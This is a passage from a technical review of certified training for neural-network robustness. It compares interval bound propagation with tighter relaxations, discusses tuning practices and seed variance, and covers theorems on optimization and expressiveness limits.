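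The two sets of changes come from different protocols. Kaulen and colleagues chose the best networks from hundreds of trials, whereas Mao and colleagues kept the established training schedule. Kaulen and colleagues also used batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128, but this probably didn't inflate the gains, since their preliminary experiments suggested that large batches hurt certified training. Their code doesn't seem to explain the gains either. When they retrained IBP and SABR on CIFAR-10 with the published settings, natural accuracy came within one point of the published figures.

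Mao and colleagues also used a different branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, with the same limit of 1,000 seconds. *CTBENCH* compares MN-BaB with a third verifier, OVAL, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two disagreed on only 15 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. The comparison doesn't include αβ-CROWN, but it suggests that switching between strong verifiers changes results by much less than most of the retuning gains.

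Retuning also changed how much SABR relied on interval bounds. On TinyImageNet, it lowered λ, the factor that scales SABR's box, from the 0.4 used in *CTBENCH* to about 0.002. The training radius was larger after retuning, but the box was still roughly 100 times smaller. The width results therefore don't show how much extra channels would help under the new settings. They could help more if wide networks benefit when training constrains their weights less, or help less if the retuned standard network already has enough capacity.

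### Retuned baselines and random variation

*CTBENCH* had already shown that earlier work undertuned its baselines. The benchmark uses a grid search, which tries values from a fixed list for each setting, and applies the same verifier to every method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99% for plain IBP and from 53.97% to 57.11% for CROWN-IBP.

Tuning all methods in the same way removed much of the best newer methods' lead over IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their lead in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points. In the benchmark's code, IBP reached 93.18% on this task with the published settings and 93.80% after tuning. Quadrupling the network's width had added only 0.09 points in the experiments of Mao and colleagues.

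The strength of L1 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, can matter more than width. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, changing it varied certified accuracy by 1.88 points, between 54.11% and 55.99%, while doubling the width added 0.33 points. The best strength may also change with width, because a wider network has more weights in the sum.

The software implementation can have an even larger effect. Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained CNN5, apparently on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with settings tuned for CNN7. Plain IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% with their code and 81.81% with an earlier implementation. The gap for MTL-IBP was only 1.04 points. Someone comparing architectures from different papers could easily mistake a difference caused by software for an effect of depth.

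Random variation between runs is also similar in size to many of the width gains. Over three seeds, *CTBENCH* reports 55.32% certified accuracy for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points. The standard deviation for SABR is 0.22 points at 2/255 and 0.62 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. By that standard, only two of the eleven width comparisons from Mao and colleagues show a clear change in certified accuracy: IBP-R at 2/255 and SABR at 8/255, both on CIFAR-10.

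### Tuning on the test set

Many of these results are also biased because the settings were chosen on the test images, so the selected network scored highest partly by chance.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, and used the test images only for the final evaluation. The fronts from tuning on the test set dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. However, some of the gap could come from having less training data, if the networks in the second experiment trained without the validation images.

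The retuning gains in the table have the same bias because they come from the searches on the test set. The original results are also biased to an unknown extent, but a search with 300 trials has more chances than a few manual attempts to find a network that scores well by luck. Kaulen and colleagues also retrained the selected CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three seeds. When accuracy was averaged over the seeds, some of these networks dominated others, so their original positions on the front were partly luck.

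In architecture comparisons, the bias is worst when one network gets more tuning than another. Giving every architecture the same number of trials, as Kaulen and colleagues did, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because accuracy may vary more from trial to trial in some architectures than in others.

Comparing networks image by image could make small differences easier to detect. In *CTBENCH*'s results for IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verifier failed to certify 771 images for CNN5 and 620 for CNN7. Most of these failures were shared, with 526 images failing for both networks. If the failures had been independent, only about 48 would have overlapped. CNN7's lead of 1.51 points therefore comes from the difference between the 245 images certified only for CNN7 and the 94 certified only for CNN5.

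### What a fair test of a larger network requires

A fair test would change either width or depth and keep everything else the same, including the points at which the network reduces the image resolution. It would tune each architecture separately on validation images and use the test images only once, at the end. The same number of trials can take more computing time on a larger network. With SABR, 100 trials took about 1.8 times as long for wide CNN7 as for the standard network, so a study should also report what the smaller network achieves when given as much computing time as the larger one.

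Each final network needs several training runs. If certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, it takes about 13 runs per architecture for a difference of 0.4 points between two architectures to equal two standard errors. Three runs are enough only for differences of about 0.8 points or more.

The study should verify all networks with the same software and at several time limits. It should report how many images remain undecided, separately from those for which an attack found a counterexample. The earlier comparison with attacks showed that a better verifier could add almost nothing to the certified accuracy of the IBP-trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH*, it could add up to 3.28 points, so the time limit could determine which of several MTL-IBP networks has the highest certified accuracy at this radius.

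Such a test would take a long time for the hybrid methods. Verifying one standard CNN7 trained with SABR takes 52 seconds per image, or about 145 hours for all 10,000 test images, so 13 runs would take nearly 1,900 hours. A 100-second limit would reduce the total to about 270 hours, but it would first be necessary to check that the shorter limit doesn't put the larger networks at a disadvantage.

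## Whether loose bounds are the real cause: optimization and expressiveness

If loose bounds limit larger networks, training on tighter bounds should give better results, especially where IBP is loosest. In many experiments, tighter bounds instead produced worse networks. The two rival explanations for the limits of IBP training are optimization and expressiveness. Under the first, good weights exist but gradient descent doesn't find them. Under the second, no network of practical size both classifies well and has tight interval bounds.

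### More precise bounds, worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared IBP with four tighter relaxations, which are bounding methods that replace each ReLU with simpler limits.

- hBox handles linear layers exactly, as affine arithmetic does, and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs.
- DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines.
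- DeepPoly, also called CROWN, has the same upper line as DeepZ. Its lower line is y = 0 if the neuron's interval reaches further below zero than above it, and y = x otherwise.
- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and DeepPoly's lines for the final bound. In this comparison it did so throughout training.

They trained and certified each network with the same relaxation. They ranked the relaxations by precision, measured as the area under each one's curve of certified accuracy against radius on one ordinarily trained MNIST network. The table shows this score and the certified accuracies after training, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

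| Relaxation | Precision score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 74.0% | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 57.0% | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 70.5% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 64.2% | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
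| DeepPoly | 3.36 | No | No | 57.3% | 70.2% | 23.4% | Out of memory |

IBP has the lowest precision but the best result in every column. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it had the best result in one of two comparisons and was narrowly behind CROWN-IBP in the other (40.4% against 41.1%).

The hBox results show that the problem is in training. On any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. It would therefore certify at least 86.8% of the images on the convolutional MNIST network trained with IBP, but training with hBox reached only 83.7%. Gradient descent with hBox failed to find weights that would have certified more images. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse.

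They explain the failures by two properties of the training loss, continuity and sensitivity.

### Jumps in the bounds

A relaxation is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make its bounds jump. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is their difference, which is always 0. When w is between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable, and hBox treats them as independent values between 0 and 1 + w. This gives the output a lower bound of −(1 + w). At w = 1 both neurons become active for every x, so hBox uses the exact formula x + w for each, and the bound jumps from −2 to 0.

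Following the slope to raise this bound from w = 0.9 decreases w, moving it away from the nearby point where the bound becomes exact. IBP's lower bound, which falls to −2 at w = 1 and stays there, is much looser but has no jump.

DeepPoly's bound jumps at weights where it switches to a different lower line for a ReLU. For the output 1 + ReLU(x + w), the true minimum is 1 as long as w is at most 1. DeepPoly finds this minimum for w between −1 and 0, but its bound drops from 1 to almost 0 just above w = 0. A large network has many neurons that can cause such jumps. IBP and DeepZ bounds, by contrast, are continuous in the weights.

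### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights by a distance δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur in these polynomials. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

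For example, suppose a neuron receives (1 + δ)x + 0.5, with x again between −1 and 1. For small δ, its interval is [−0.5 − δ, 1.5 + δ]. After ReLU, IBP's bounds are 0 and 1.5 + δ, both straight lines in δ. DeepZ's lower bound is

−(1.5 + δ)(0.5 + δ) / (2 + 2δ),

a quadratic divided by a linear function. The next layer adds many fractions with different denominators, and putting them over a common denominator raises the degree.

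IBP and hBox have a sensitivity of 1 at any depth and width. For DeepZ and DeepPoly, the sensitivity of a network with n weight layers and M neurons per layer can reach

2 · 3^(n−2) · M^(n−1).

For seven layers of 512 neurons, the formula gives an upper limit of about 9 × 10¹⁸ on the degree. Adding a layer multiplies this limit by 1,536, and doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Tighter relaxations may therefore become hardest to train in the networks where IBP is loosest. However, the actual degree may be lower, and a high degree does little harm if the coefficients are small.

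This explains why tighter relaxations fail. It doesn't explain why IBP itself gives worse networks beyond seven layers, because IBP's sensitivity doesn't grow with depth. But the sensitivity measure varies only the first layer. In a deep linear network, the IBP radius is a product with one matrix per layer, so when all layers change together, the radius has a degree equal to the number of layers. Depth can therefore make the IBP loss harder to optimize in a way this measure doesn't capture.

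### A smooth loss during warm-up

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) tracked the loss on CIFAR-10 as ε rose to 8/255. The tighter methods started with lower losses, 0.85 for CAP (equivalent to DeepZ) and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP, compared with 1.64 for IBP. But IBP ended with the lowest test error, 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for CAP and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP.

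Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to smoothness. Along each gradient step, the loss varied much more for CAP and CROWN-IBP than for IBP, and their successive gradients often pointed in different directions. In their analysis, each relaxation limits the output by a linear function of the input, and the slope of that function depends on the weights. They bound how far the loss gradient can change between two steps, and two of the three terms in that bound come from this slope. IBP uses constant limits, so its slope is always zero and both terms vanish.

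They then designed a relaxation that is about as tight as CROWN-IBP's but has more zero slopes. It started at the same loss as CROWN-IBP, 1.20, and ended with a test error of 70.92%, the lowest of the four. Tighter bounds therefore helped once the loss was smooth enough to train. At the smaller radius of 2/255, CAP tended to do best even without this change.

Current practice reflects the same trade-off. In their CROWN-IBP runs, Kaulen and colleagues use the tighter bounds only to stabilize the start of training. De Palma still attributes the success of loose relaxations to their smoothness and continuity.

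### Smoothing the loss of a tight relaxation

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, keep the tight relaxation and smooth its loss. They replace the loss L(θ) at the weights θ with its average over small random changes to the weights,

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)],

where each entry of η is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and that its local minima are shallower. The amount of smoothing matters. In a small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum of the DeepPoly loss in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened almost the whole loss.

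The average has to be estimated from samples. One method, PGPE, compares the loss at θ + η and θ − η for many random η and needs no gradients. The table shows certified accuracies for the three-layer CNN3, all computed with the same branch-and-bound verifier.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | DeepPoly | IBP with PGPE | DeepPoly with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
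| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP beats DeepPoly in every row when both are trained with ordinary gradients, but loses in every row when both are trained with PGPE. This is strong evidence that optimization causes the paradox. But PGPE is a weak optimizer, because its samples cover only 128 directions at a time in a network with thousands of weights. It makes IBP worse in every row, and at the two larger radii DeepPoly trained with PGPE still loses to IBP trained with ordinary gradients.

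### Whether the gain grows with network size

Another method, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed sets of weights. It is up to 40 times as fast as PGPE, so Balauca and colleagues could train the five-layer CNN5 and a wider version, CNN5-L. The table shows certified accuracies for three sizes of network.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Parameters | IBP | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with RGS |
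|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN3 | 5,200 | 91.23% | – | 90.04% | 91.88% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5 | 166,000 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5-L | 1.25 million | – | 97.17% | – | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN3 | 6,800 | 37.69% | – | 36.72% | 41.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5-L | 1.25 million | – | 56.36% | – | 59.34% |

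Tight bounds did better relative to IBP on CNN5 than on CNN3. On CIFAR-10, unsmoothed DeepPoly was 1.0 points below IBP with CNN3 and 7.8 points above it with CNN5. On MNIST, it went from 1.2 points below to 0.1 above. Balauca and colleagues see this as a sign that precision matters more in deeper networks, as the looseness explanation predicts. However, CNN5 also has about 30 to 40 times as many parameters as CNN3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

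Smoothing helped the larger network less. RGS raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points for CNN3 and 1.8 points for CNN5, and on MNIST by 1.8 and 1.2 points. If optimization trouble grew quickly with size, smoothing should have helped the larger network more, unless two samples are too few to smooth its loss properly.

The comparison between CNN5 and CNN5-L is closer to a test of width. Smoothed DeepPoly's lead over MTL-IBP grew from 1.1 points on CNN5 to 3.0 on CNN5-L for CIFAR-10, but shrank from 0.9 to 0.4 points for MNIST. Looser bounds in wider networks could explain the larger lead on CIFAR-10 but not the smaller one on MNIST, although MNIST accuracy was already above 97%, which left little room for a gain.

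On CNN5, smoothed DeepPoly beat plain IBP by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP beat plain IBP by 8.5 points with ordinary interval bounds, by giving them less weight in the loss. Most of the improvement at this radius therefore doesn't require tight bounds, and plain IBP's disadvantage comes mainly from how strongly its loss constrains the network's weights.

The gains disappear at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN5 reached 25.25% with smoothed DeepPoly and 29.12% with IBP. Starting the smoothed training from the IBP network's weights raised the result to 29.25%, slightly below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii leave so many neurons unstable that a network needs IBP's strong regularization to become certifiable.

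None of these networks has more than five layers. Training CNN7 with DeepPoly is too computationally demanding, so the experiments don't reach the depth at which IBP-trained networks begin to get worse. CNN5-L reached 59.34% with about a fourteenth of CNN7's parameters. This is higher than the 55.99% CNN7 reached with plain IBP, but lower than the more than 63% it reached with MTL-IBP.

More recent work has also improved training without changing the relaxation. De Palma trains a network adversarially, then uses it as a teacher for a certified network of the same architecture. An extra loss term pulls a mixture of the certified network's last-hidden-layer values on adversarial examples and that layer's interval bounds towards the teacher's last hidden layer. This significantly improved the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. The architecture stayed the same, so earlier training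 had not used all of its capacity.

### Accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that interval bounds alone don't rule out accurate networks. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ above zero, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. So for any robust classifier, there is a network with almost the same outputs that IBP can certify almost as well as a complete verifier could certify the original.

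The theorem works because many networks compute the same function, and IBP is more precise on some than on others. One of the paper's examples is a function that equals 1 below x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these formulas compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For inputs between 0 and 2, IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. The second has an extra layer, which cuts off impossible values.

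The general construction cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it builds a small network whose interval bounds always stay within the slice. The network adds up bumps, each equal to 1 on one rectangle of a fine grid and 0 a short distance outside it, and caps the sum at 1. If the function lies clearly above or below a slice everywhere in the box, IBP computes that slice's bounds exactly. Only two slices near each end of the true range can cause an error, so each bound is off by at most δ.

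These networks are enormous. A single bump over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image takes 15 layers and 18,431 ReLUs, so CNN7 has only enough neurons for about 12 bumps. The number of bumps can grow with the number of grid cells, and a grid that splits the range of each input in two has 2^3,072 cells, or about 10^925.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Its construction is also exponentially large, and the paper shows that no efficient general construction exists under a standard assumption of complexity theory. This is because a single IBP pass through such a network would give the approximate range of the original function. Finding that range is harder than any NP-complete problem when the function is itself a neural network with outputs between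 0 and 1 and the allowed error is below 1/2. Even someone who already has a robust network may therefore find it hard to build an equivalent that IBP can certify. This is a worst-case result, and the functions that classify images may be easier.

### What IBP cannot certify

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) identifies a limit that applies to every architecture. Consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the correct output is positive at 0 and negative at the other two. The function 1 − |x| classifies them robustly at every radius below 1. A ReLU network can compute this function as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For inputs between −r and r, however, IBP gives the interval [1 − 2r, 1], so it certifies the point at 0 only for r below 1/2.

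Other networks do better, but IBP cannot certify any of them at every radius below 1. A network that is robust at all these radii must be zero at −1 and at 1, because its output changes sign there. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, then the IBP interval for some box strictly between them contains that output. IBP therefore cannot exclude zero for some box inside (−1, 1), so certification fails at some radius below 1. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks of any size.

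This theorem doesn't contradict universal approximation. For a fixed radius such as 0.99, a network with a small enough δ is certifiable at all three points. Certification is impossible only when a single network has to work at every radius up to 1, where the margin shrinks to zero. Certified training usually fixes a radius in advance, so we can infer little from this theorem about the accuracy CNN7 can reach.

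Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit at a fixed radius for networks with one hidden layer. The data points are spaced 2 apart, their labels alternate between 1 and −1, and the network's output must equal the label at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP can't certify any such network on 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up), however wide the hidden layer is. For α = 0.1, that means 25 or more points. Universal approximation shows that deeper networks can avoid this limit. IBP therefore needs some depth, but CNN7 already has six hidden layers.

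Under tighter relaxations, ReLU networks can express more functions with exact bounds. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), some convex piecewise linear functions of one input have no ReLU network with exact IBP bounds, but suitable networks exist for all of them under DeepPoly. With two or more inputs, however, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for max(x, y) on every box, whichever network computes it. For example, when x and y are between 0 and 1, its upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

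*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that relaxations that bound several neurons together also can't be exact for all ReLU networks, but that adding a polynomial number of carefully designed neurons can make them exact. This doesn't work for relaxations that treat each ReLU separately.

### From existence to training

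An existence theorem describes the best weights that a large enough network could have. Training starts from random weights in a network of fixed size and adjusts them in small steps along the gradient, using only a finite set of images. Baader, Mirman and Vechev therefore say that if training fails to find a certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimizer failed. Their theorem doesn't establish which is true for CNN7.

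Optimization and expressiveness are easier to separate for depth. Extra layers can copy their input, so adding them doesn't remove any solutions. The drop beyond seven layers must therefore come from training, though loose bounds may be what makes training difficult.

### Where the explanations disagree

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone in networks of CNN7's size or larger.

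| Explanation | More depth | More width | Tighter bounds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds | Large harm | Smaller harm | Gain, especially in deep networks |
| Optimization | Harm that better training can reduce | Little change or a gain | Harm unless the loss is smooth |
| Expressiveness | No harm, possibly a gain | No harm, possibly a gain | No harm, possibly a gain |

The small gains from width are evidence against loose bounds being the only cause, unless the added capacity outweighs the lost precision. Some evidence for the loose-bounds explanation comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues made IBP artificially looser while keeping its loss continuous. As they raised the looseness setting from 0.01 to 1, 3 and 5, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, 45.4% and 13.4%. Loose bounds can therefore greatly reduce certified accuracy even without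 jumps in the loss, but the experiment doesn't show that the looseness remaining in a trained CNN7 does so.

Optimization best explains the paradox and the failure of deeper networks to copy shallower ones. This explanation is weakened by the fact that the IBP loss, at any depth, has neither of the known defects of tight relaxations, discontinuity and high sensitivity. The best reply is that IBP has a different defect, which is that its loss can grow exponentially with depth, as the results of Exp-IBP on an 18-layer network suggest. However, in the depth sweep, networks with more than seven layers did worse than CNN7 despite measures to control box size.

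Limited expressiveness can't explain why depth does harm, but it could explain why all IBP-trained networks remain far less accurate than ordinary ones. The universal approximation theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives no guarantee for networks of practical size, where requiring tight bounds may exclude most of the useful functions. Retuning and De Palma's teacher networks both improved CNN7's results, so it had not reached such a limit under earlier training methods.

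Training seven- and nine-layer networks with smoothed DeepPoly would distinguish the explanations more clearly. If depth hurts because the bounds are loose, the nine-layer network should catch up with the seven-layer one. If it still fits the training images worse, optimization is more likely the cause. DeepPoly is currently too computationally demanding for this experiment at the size of CNN7, but narrower networks of the same depths might make it feasible.
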